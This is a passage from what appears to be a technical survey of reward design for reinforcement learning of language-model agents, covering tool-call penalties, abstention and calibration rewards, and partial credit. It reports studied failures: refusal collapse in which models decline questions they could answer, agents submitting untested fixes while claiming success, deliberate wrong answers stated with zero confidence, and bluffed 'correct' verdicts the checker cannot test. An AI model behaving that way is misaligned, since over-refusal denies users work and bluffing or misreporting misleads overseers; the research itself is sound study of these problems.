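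The effect of a penalty also depends on what the developer counts. An agent penalized per turn can reduce the penalty by packing several commands into one turn, and an agent penalized per call can do so by writing one script that replaces ten calls. Xie and colleagues give every tool the same penalty and acknowledge that real tools differ in delay and expense.

### Needless and redundant searches

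A search can be wasteful because the agent already knew the answer or had already found what it needed. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, treat these as two problems with different remedies. They first trained a search agent by rewarding only its final answer. By step 50 of training, it searched in almost every attempt, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

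A fixed penalty on searches sharply reduced their number, but accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. One difficulty is that the right number of searches changes as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Their method, SAAS, therefore keeps testing what the model knows. For each question, the current model makes one group of attempts with search switched off and another with search switched on. The charge depends on the results:

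- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search is needless and has a price.
- If no attempt without search is right but some attempt with search is, only redundant searches have a price. These are the searches beyond the smallest number in any successful attempt.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer. Training has two stages, and the penalty starts only once accuracy has stopped improving.

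On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 45.8% of the time with 1.13 searches per question. HiPRAG, the most accurate earlier method tested, was right 43.6% of the time with 1.89 searches. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS used less than half as many searches as HiPRAG (0.97 against 2.19) but was about one percentage point less accurate. Redundant searches fell to 6% of the total, compared with 20% for HiPRAG. Needless searches were harder to remove. The larger model still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with all of them for HiPRAG.

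The delay before the charge starts seems important. When Tang, Yang and colleagues applied the charge from the beginning, the smaller model made slightly fewer searches (0.95 per question), but its accuracy fell to 40.9%. The model had probably learned to avoid searching before it learned to search well. Accuracy also fell, to 42.8%, when they used the untrained model to decide which questions need a search and never updated those decisions.

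### Paying for coverage, precision or both

A reward can also include the price of calls without a separate deduction. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained agents on questions that break down into sub-tasks, most of which need a tool. If an agent solves m of n sub-tasks with c calls, its recall is m/n and its precision is m/c. The main reward is the F1 score of the two, which simplifies to

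2m/(n + c).

For a question with four sub-tasks, the three possible rewards are:

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-task solved, 1 call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All four solved, 5 calls | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All four solved, 20 calls | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Each reward implies a different rule for when the agent should stop making calls. Suppose another call has a chance s of solving one more sub-task. With recall alone, the call is worth making whenever s is above zero, and a useless call doesn't lower the reward. With precision alone, s has to exceed the current precision, m/c, so an agent that solves the easiest sub-task with its first call already has the maximum reward and should stop. With F1, s has to exceed m/(n + c), which is half the current reward. This threshold is zero until the agent solves a sub-task, so a failing agent gains nothing by giving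 up early.

The researchers trained the same starting model with each reward, using the same data and settings. With recall alone, the agent kept making more calls, and the number of turns rose rapidly until attempts were so long that training became unstable and collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply. The agent became too cautious for tasks with several steps, and training later collapsed too. With F1, both the number of turns and the training stayed stable.

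These results fit the stopping rules well. But a recall reward doesn't penalize useless calls or reward them, so something else may have added to the growth. One possible cause is the update rule, which gives every token equal weight, as the token-level loss did when Ring-Zero's responses grew.

Reinforcement learning with the F1 reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL Multi-Turn from 48.5% to 58.1% without reducing the average number of steps per sub-task, which went from 3.1 to 3.2. The agent did worse when Tian and colleagues trained it with only the tools each question required than when they mixed in irrelevant ones, which gave it wrong tools to reject. As the table shows, F1 still gives a higher reward for solving one sub-task and stopping than for solving all four slowly.

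Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the same problem with recall. Part of their reward is coverage, the share of the reference solution's steps that the agent's calls match in the right order. Every extra call is another chance to match a step, so coverage alone encourages more calls. To counter this, they added a penalty for exceeding a budget. In most of their models, the penalty shrank towards zero during training as the models learned to stay within the budget. Abdelaziz and colleagues compare the versions with and without the penalty by benchmark score, so ASTRA's turn counts are more direct evidence of the problem.

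### When a charge drives out tool use

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, work out when a charge makes tools not worth using. Their agent answers questions about live video. It sees the four latest frames and can answer immediately, zoom in, look back at earlier events or wait for more frames. The reward includes a charge for the visual tokens each choice adds. Answering immediately earns more on average than using a tool if

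gain in accuracy < charge/(1 + w),

where w is the deduction for a wrong answer. The deduction makes tools more attractive, because correcting an answer then gains 1 + w instead of 1. If even the most helpful tool falls short of this threshold at the lowest charge, tool use gets a negative expected advantage under GRPO and becomes rarer. This can happen with multiple-choice questions, where a guess from blurry frames is often right.

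To counter this, they added a bonus for useful evidence. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without what the tool found. The agent earns the bonus if the evidence raises that probability and its final answer is right. The table compares results with and without the bonus. Both versions included the charge.

| Model | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
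|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.1% | 57.8%, zooms on 0% of questions | 62.6%, zooms on 12% |
| 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 62.3%, zooms on 15% | 67.9%, zooms on 26% |

Without the bonus, reinforcement learning made both models less accurate than before. But the charge may not be the main cause. It was at most 0.03 and w was 0.5, so a tool that added more than two percentage points of accuracy was worth using. On questions about the current scene, allowing the trained 7-billion-parameter model to zoom raised its accuracy by almost eleven points. Another possible cause is that this model's habit of zooming was weak to begin with, since it zoomed on only 0.06% of questions before any fine-tuning. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a version with neither the charge nor the bonus.

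The clearest collapses happen when nothing rewards success. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only a penalty for steps that the proof checker rejected. The success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, because the surest way to avoid errors is not to attempt the proof. They call this the inaction trap. SlimSearcher's efficiency-only version also collapsed, making almost no tool calls on BrowseComp and GAIA. That version had no reward for correct answers, so it shows the effect of an efficiency penalty alone, not the effect of penalizing failed attempts as well as successful ones.

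Penalties can work well alongside a reward for success, particularly if they target specific mistakes rather than every call. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a directory, in a benchmark of command-line tasks. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The success rate stayed around 10%, so it's less clear how a more capable agent would respond. On another task, with four stages of file operations, a penalty for every step made training less efficient.

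For coding agents, this suggests penalizing repeated failed commands but not first tries. Li and Shi tried this on software bugs with an 8-billion-parameter model, and also rewarded running tests and making edits. The model repeated failed commands less often and ran more tests, but it still fixed essentially no bugs.

### Answering from memory instead of checking

Suppose the agent working on DeepChem has a fix that is right 80% of the time, or 95% of the time if it first runs a script and corrects any error it finds. If running the script subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the agent gets a higher average reward by submitting the fix untested, and its share of wrong fixes rises from 5% to 20%. If it also writes "this fixes the bug", the user can't tell from that sentence that the fix is untested. The agent gets the same reward whether or not it admits this.

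SAAS could create a similar risk, even though it penalizes searches only when the answer is correct. Two correct answers without search are enough for it to penalize every search for that question, even if other attempts without search were wrong. This gives the agent a reason to rely on memory that is only sometimes correct.

The most extreme measured case of answering without checking is SlimSearcher's efficiency-only version, which averaged 0.07 rounds of tool calls on GAIA and got about 86% of the questions wrong. Xie and colleagues describe its responses as immediate and vacuous, yet it wrote an average of about 4,200 tokens per question, so a long answer doesn't show that an agent has looked anything up.

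The video study comes closer to measuring honesty, because some of its questions ask about events that never happened, and the right response is to say so. The trained 7-billion-parameter model handled 86.6% of these correctly when it had to answer from the latest frames, and 99.5% when it could use a tool to look back. The researchers switched the tool off instead of penalizing its use, but a penalty that stopped the model from using the tool would have a similar effect.

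Looking back at earlier frames helped only because a separate step checked whether they showed the event. When Li, Gao and colleagues gave the model eight more frames without this check, it handled only 29.0% of these questions correctly. More evidence can make false answers more common if the agent doesn't judge whether the evidence is relevant.

Neither experiment measured how often an agent claims to have checked something it hadn't. Developers could measure this fairly easily by comparing such claims with the log of tool calls. They could also reward an agent for truthfully saying it answered from memory, since penalizing tool calls, turns or compute doesn't by itself give it a reason to say so.

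### When the agent does too little

Sometimes an agent needs to make more tool calls. A charge would have made the code-judging agent described earlier worse, because it had already learned to reject programs without testing them. Before any training, SlimSearcher's 30-billion-parameter model got 33.9% on GAIA with 11.6 rounds of tool calls. After learning from successful research attempts, it got 66.5% with 24.5 rounds. It had also learned how to search, so the extra rounds don't account for the whole gain.

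*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives successful attempts a limited bonus for searching more, rather than a charge. Suppose a right answer earns an extra 0.02 per search, up to 0.1. An agent that fails gets no bonus however much it searches, and the bonus stops growing after five searches. But when all eight attempts at an easy question succeed, GRPO would favour five searches even for a well-known fact, so this kind of bonus suits hard tasks better than easy ones.

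A developer can find out whether an agent is doing too little or wasting calls by comparing its attempts at the same task. If attempts with more calls pass more often and the agent usually stops well before its limit, it is probably doing too little. If attempts with more calls don't pass more often, some of the calls are probably wasted. The problem can change during training, which is a reason to let an agent learn to use its tools before penalizing it for using them.

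A bonus can't reinforce something the agent never tries. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule, and every method that used only rewards ended with no successes. After one demonstration, the model learned to complete the task every time.

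## Charging for wrong answers and paying for admitted doubt

Penalties for length and tool calls discourage extra effort, but a quick guess still scores higher on average than admitting doubt. To change that, a developer has to score a wrong answer below "I don't know".

### Negative marking

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses k and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

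p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. At k = 1, the DeepChem patch with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.90 on average, so the agent does better by admitting failure.

A reward for admitting doubt can have the same effect as a deduction for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k, adding k to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + k gives 1, k/(1 + k) and 0. Neither step changes which choice is best. Deducting 3 for a wrong answer is therefore equivalent to deducting nothing and giving 0.75 for "I don't know".

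### Three-level rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on factual questions with retrieved documents. They used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
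| Pass-fail reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with the three-level reward produced 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones per hundred questions than training with the pass-fail reward. Pass-fail training almost eliminated abstention, much as it reduced refusals in the Hallucination Tax study.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a, answering gives the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On one benchmark, as the threshold rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%.

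They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 works best. But they score models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what that reward trains for. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which can't be determined by a training experiment.

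### Training that ends in refusing everything

The main failure of three-level rewards is that the model can learn to refuse every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. A refusal reward of 0.05 should make the agent refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but when they trained the agent from scratch, it refused 99.9% of questions. Trained without a reward for refusing, it answered 49.3% correctly.

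GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why such a small reward had such a large effect, because it enlarges small differences in reward, as it does with length penalties. In a group of two refusals and six wrong answers, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, whether the reward for refusing is 0.05 or 0.5. A pass gets the same advantage when two of eight attempts pass, so in a group without a right answer, training pushes the model towards refusing as strongly as it would otherwise push it towards answering correctly.

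In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, groups of attempts with only wrong answers and refusals dominate what a model learns about abstaining. Once every attempt is a refusal, learning stops. They call this the "abstention trap".

An agent that can already search is less prone to refusing too often. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a stronger model's research attempts before they introduced a reward for refusing. It then refused 24% of the time with a refusal reward of 0.2 and 44% of the time with a reward of 0.8.

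The threshold matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | 2-billion-parameter model declines | 4-billion-parameter model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
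| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, the smaller model was right about 45% of the time and the larger one about 65%. The smaller model's refusals jumped when the threshold rose above its average accuracy. Ideally it would have kept answering the questions it was likely to get right, but at the highest threshold it answered none. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

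*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens. If a model is right 60% of the time and the penalty k for a wrong answer is 3, answering everything earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. Refusing everything earns 0, so refusing more often raises the average reward. If the model's tendency to answer is largely shared across questions, it also starts refusing questions it could have answered. The average reward still climbs towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

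A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't reliably prevent refusals from taking over. Let s be the probability that the model answers. The push from the reward and the penalty's pull back towards the base model both contain the factor s(1 − s), which falls from 0.25 when s is 0.5 to about 0.01 when s is 0.01. Both therefore weaken as refusals take over. The proofs cover simplified models, but in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, training made the model refuse questions that it could still solve within ten steps.

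GRPO's division can also change the threshold the developer set. If only one attempt in eight gives an answer, that attempt's advantage is +2.65 when the answer is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whatever the value of k. So once answers are rare, training favours answering whenever p is above 50%, even if the developer chose k = 4.5 to set the threshold at 82%.

Training can also fail in the opposite way, leaving a model that never abstains. On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues' smaller model almost never said "I don't know" before training. It never did after training with an abstention reward of −0.25, probably because there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce.

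### Keeping refusals selective

Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed refusal reward with one that adapts to the question. They first measure p, the share of attempts in which a version of the agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. Refusing then earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting they call the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time earns 0.21, less than the 0.30 it would earn on average by trying. For a question it gets right 5% of the time, refusing earns 0.45, more than the average of 0.05 for trying, so it should refuse.

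The reward also falls if the agent refuses more often than these estimates imply, and approaches −1 if it refuses everything. This penalty probably does the most to prevent a collapse, because the adaptive rewards for refusing hard questions are far larger than the 0.05 reward that caused one.

An agent trained from scratch with γ = 0.2 refused 25% of questions and got 46% right. An agent that had first learned to search refused 19%. The precision of its answers rose from 56% to 66%, while its accuracy over all questions fell only from 55% to 53%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 gave similar precision but lower accuracy, at 49%.

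Gao and colleagues base the reward for refusing on a group of attempts at the same question. Refusing scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any attempt is right, and 1 if none is. They also use a plain pass-fail reward on part of the data at first, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to refuse. On one set of factual questions, their 8-billion-parameter model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for a fixed three-level reward. A pass-fail reward led to 56.3% right, so even their method lost many right answers.

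Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the training objective instead. They began with a maze in which an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, c for retreating to a safe square and 0 for failing. With standard training, the agent almost stopped retreating at c = 0.1 and did nothing else at c = 0.3 or above. Their objective is

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error).

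The logarithm gives extra weight to successes when they are rare. Suppose c is 0.4 and eight attempts include one success, five retreats and two errors. Under standard training, a retreat earns slightly more than the group average of 0.375, so it becomes more likely. Under the new objective, the success has an advantage of about +0.54 and each retreat about −0.06, so training makes success more likely and retreat less likely. This doesn't help when all eight attempts are retreats.

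They also trained language models to abstain on mathematics, with an instruction in each prompt about how cautious to be. On AIME problems, going from the least to the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, but it would have solved few of them.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

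An abstention hides whatever the model does know. If the model gives its best answer with a probability, the reader can decide whether to rely on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

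where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If p is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. A truthful model earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

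However, the incentive to be right is weaker on hard questions. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a pass-fail reward but only 0.0075 to this one. Damani and colleagues found little sign of harm from this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about several documents and, separately, on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

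| Training and test | Accuracy, pass-fail | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, pass-fail | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Documents, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

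On familiar questions, RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate with almost no loss in the accuracy of its answers. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error roughly halved but stayed above 20 percentage points, and the model could still assign high confidence to contradictory answers.

The better-calibrated responses were longer, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92 on the document questions, partly because the model discussed its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip that discussion, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A length penalty that removed the discussion could therefore make the model's stated confidence less reliable.

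A developer can treat an answer as an abstention when the model's confidence in it falls below a cutoff. On mathematics, Arora and colleagues found that their method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR with a cutoff. But a developer can change the cutoff after training, which isn't possible with the single threshold built into a three-level reward.

RLCR's reward is an average of negative-marking exams with different thresholds. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging exams in this way rewards truthful confidence. Suppose the examiner draws a threshold t with density 2(1 − t) and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and the model's answer counts only if its confidence q is above t. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², exactly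 as in RLCR.

### Confidence rewards that models can exploit

A model rewarded only for calibration can get full reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, because that confidence is perfectly accurate. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only the squared-error term, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Adding a reward for correctness closes the loophole only if the reward is large enough relative to the deduction. If the developer doubles RLCR's deduction, a model that truthfully reports its confidence p earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by getting those hard questions wrong. A deduction based on the logarithm of the confidence creates the same incentive when p is below about 0.65.

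The table shows accuracy on document questions, some of which lacked a document needed for the answer.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled deduction | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic deduction | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the deduction cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one set of mathematics problems, both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while on another the doubled deduction hardly changed it.

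By the end of training, the model sometimes just wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply is honest, but the model was giving it on questions it could sometimes have answered, much like the refusal collapse under three-level rewards.

Tan and colleagues prove a result that gives a simple test for this flaw. If a reward favours truthful confidence, the model can't gain by being wrong as long as a right answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer stated the same way. RLCR passes this test because both answers earn about 0. The version with the doubled deduction fails because the right answer earns about −1 and the wrong one about 0.

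### When an unchecked claim pays

Refusing is safe under a three-level reward because it earns the same whatever the truth is. A false claim can also be safe. Suppose an agent reviews programs, like the one described earlier. A checker can confirm "buggy" if the agent gives an input that makes the program fail, but no test can confirm "correct". A developer who wants the agent to recognize correct programs has to reward "correct" anyway, so the agent always earns the reward when it falsely answers "correct" about a program whose bugs the tests miss.

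Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study when training teaches a model to bluff. Let b be the reward for the unchecked claim, r the reward for an honest verdict with evidence that the checker accepts, and p the chance that the checker accepts it. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b and the honest verdict earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr/b > 1.

With b = 0.6 and p = 0.77, for example, r has to be above 0.78.

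Negative marking is a special case in which "I don't know" is the unchecked claim. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and "I don't know" scores 0. Adding k to every reward gives b = k for "I don't know" and r = 1 + k for a correct answer. The condition becomes p > k/(1 + k), where p is the chance of answering correctly. Here honesty means answering, and a collapse means falsely claiming not to know.

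The researchers tested the condition in seven settings with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The logic puzzles ask whether a conclusion follows from some rules. A proof can support "yes", and a full list of everything that does follow can support "no". The researchers deliberately rewarded "yes" without a valid proof, to imitate a claim that nobody can check. In the programming task, the reward for "correct" likewise ignored tests that could have shown the claim was false. A run counted as surviving if at least 60% of its verdicts were honest at the end, and as collapsed if at most 20% were. The last two columns show the pr/b ratio closest to the threshold among those where every run collapsed, and the closest among those where every run survived.

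| Setting | p before training | All runs collapsed | All runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after practice with valid proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after practice with valid proofs | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
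| School mathematics, abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. This supports the rule well for one with no fitted constants, although most entries rest on one or two runs. In the mathematics setting, the predicted limit for k was 2.34. At four times that value, the model refused at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

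These experiments use GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. That division would change the threshold, so a developer can't apply the rule unchanged to the original GRPO.

### The race just below the line

Honest verdicts survived in some runs where pr/b started slightly below 1, because p can rise during training. At first bluffing gets more reward, so honest verdicts become rarer. But the checker rewards only evidence that works, so the remaining honest verdicts improve and p rises. If pr/b passes 1 while honest verdicts are still common, they become more frequent again, and otherwise bluffs replace them.

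On the two-level puzzles, all four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Over the same period, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. One of the two runs that started at 0.93 survived. On the three-level puzzles, none of the three runs that started at 0.92 survived, although they ended 20% to 47% honest.

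To test whether the checker was responsible, the researchers ran a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random with probability p. It had the same average reward at the start but didn't favour better evidence. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the line, five runs with the checker survived and none with the lottery did. This is strong evidence that a checker helps honesty by improving the model's evidence, not only by setting the average reward.

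### The early dip and the harm at a ratio of 3

Just above 1, honesty often falls before it rises, because the same two verdicts apply to every program. On a correct program, "correct" is the right answer, and training that reinforces it there also makes it more likely on buggy programs. Honesty therefore rises from the start only if, roughly,

pr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the strength of the push from correct programs relative to that from buggy ones. As the model learns to recognize correct programs, its attempts at them all agree, their advantages disappear and κ shrinks towards zero.

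In the programming task, 1 + κ started at about 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose back to 39% by step 100. A developer who had stopped at step 30 would have thought the reward had failed. A model trained without the correct programs showed no such dip, but after 30 steps it called every correct program buggy.

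A high ratio causes similar harm even when the training set includes correct programs. Training on buggy programs pushes the model towards answering "buggy", and this effect spreads to correct programs. Above a ratio of about 2.2, it should outweigh the push towards "correct" from training on the correct programs.

| Share of correct programs called correct | Before training | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
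|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught about nine in ten buggy programs but also rejected about half of the correct ones. A developer who measured only the share of buggy programs caught would have seen an improvement. Each result for a trained model comes from a single run, but the two models showed the same pattern. On the logic puzzles, where the predicted ceiling was higher, ratios up to 3 did little harm.

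### Paying generously first, then cutting

Training at a high ratio raises p and lets κ shrink. The model can then stay honest at a ratio that would have been too low at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training with the checker at a ratio above 1, measuring p again, and cutting r once the new p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1.

They trained a model on the two-level puzzles for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, as calculated with the original p. The actual ratio, calculated with the improved p, was 1.06. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps and avoided the deep dip of the runs that started at 0.95.

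The benefit was clearer on the three-level puzzles. In the first phase, the model earned a reward only for valid evidence, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At a ratio of r to b where the original model had fallen to between 4% and 15% honest, the improved model never fell below 67% in three runs and ended at about 80%. All three runs started from the same improved model. The schedule remains untested on programs, where a generous first phase could push the ratio above the ceiling.

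### Statements that no checker can settle

Every reward in this section depends on a checker, so the model learns to predict what the checker will accept rather than what is true. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time and the checker also accepts a tenth of its wrong answers, RLCR favours a stated confidence of 73%. If the checker always accepts a particular false statement, the model gets the highest reward by asserting it with complete confidence.

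Refusing to reward unproved claims solves the problem only where every true verdict can be proved. On the logic puzzles, models that earned a reward only for valid evidence stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. But in the programming task, if "correct" earned a reward of 0, only "buggy" could earn anything, so the model would do best to call every program buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov prove that bluffing can't be the better choice for both verdicts at once if the model can sometimes give valid evidence for each and valid evidence earns more than rejected evidence. A developer can therefore choose which of the two false claims to guard against, but may not be able to rule out both.

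Three-level rewards don't check whether a model that says "I don't know" is telling the truth. The mathematics model that refused problems it had always solved earned the same reward for each refusal as a model that couldn't solve them. Such a reward can therefore make wrong answers rarer without making the model truthful about what it knows.

For questions with no checkable answer, a developer has to rely on habits the model learned from questions that have one. RLCR's results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that accurate confidence partly carries over. But those datasets also had known answers, and confidence could be much less accurate on a disputed historical question or a long-term forecast.

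Another possibility is to look inside the model. Before training on the two-level puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the conclusion followed. In ten models that had since collapsed into bluffing, the classifier's scores still ranked a true case above a false one 92% to 99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it labelled most of the false cases as true. Finding a new cutoff would again require cases with known answers.

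## Partial credit for incomplete work

A pass-fail reward gives a nearly finished attempt the same 0 as an empty one, while partial credit gives it a score between 0 and full credit. Developers use partial credit mainly on hard tasks, where almost every attempt fails and a pass-fail reward gives the agent little to learn from. However, the agent may find a way to earn partial credit without getting closer to finishing the task.

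### Groups in which every attempt fails

If a model passes 5% of its attempts at a task, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Under GRPO, those groups have no effect on training. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups have no effect.

With partial credit, failed attempts can receive different rewards. If one of eight failed attempts passes six of ten tests and the others pass none, a reward equal to the share of tests passed is 0.6 for that attempt and 0 for the others. The average is 0.075, so the better attempt gets an advantage of +0.525 and the others get −0.075, and training reinforces the attempt that came closest to passing.

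Larger groups also help. At a 5% pass rate, only 19% of groups of 32 attempts fail entirely. When just one of the 32 passes, it has a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so gives that attempt an advantage of about +5.6. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 32 and a pass-fail reward to train small models in less common programming languages, such as Lua and Fortran. In two languages, the reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, which wasted computing, but an initial accuracy as low as 0.09% was enough for a model to start learning.

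### Four forms of partial credit

| Form | What earns credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests | Each test that the result passes | 7 tests out of 10 earn 0.7 |
| Staged milestones | Each stage that the attempt reaches | A program that runs but prints nothing earns 0.4 |
| Step scores | Each step that a program or model judges useful | A search that finds a needed fact earns 0.8 |
| Rubric | Each criterion on a list that the answer meets | Four of five equal criteria earn 0.8 |

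The simplest form of partial credit is the share of tests passed, which Plesner and colleagues used in their Python experiment. Such a score makes no difference in the DeepChem task, which has only one test, and it still gives 0 to every attempt that passes no tests.

Staged milestones can separate those attempts too. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, found that about 60% of failed programs on a set of contest problems gave wrong output and about 25% printed nothing. Their scale therefore gives 0.2 to a program with valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. If it passes k of T tests, it earns

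0.6 + 0.4 × k/T.

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", that a language model checks one by one. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Rubrics make it possible to train on open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer.

### Evidence that graded rewards help

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared pass-fail and graded rewards on the same attempts. The agent, a 14-billion-parameter model, handles customer requests for a simulated shop, and a checker examines the shop's database at the end of each attempt. The graded reward measures how many of the required database changes the agent made. For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of attempts, updated the model once with each reward and tested the updated models on other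 tasks.

| Reward | Test score | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.522 | |
| Pass-fail | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Graded | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Graded, rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.560 | +0.038 |

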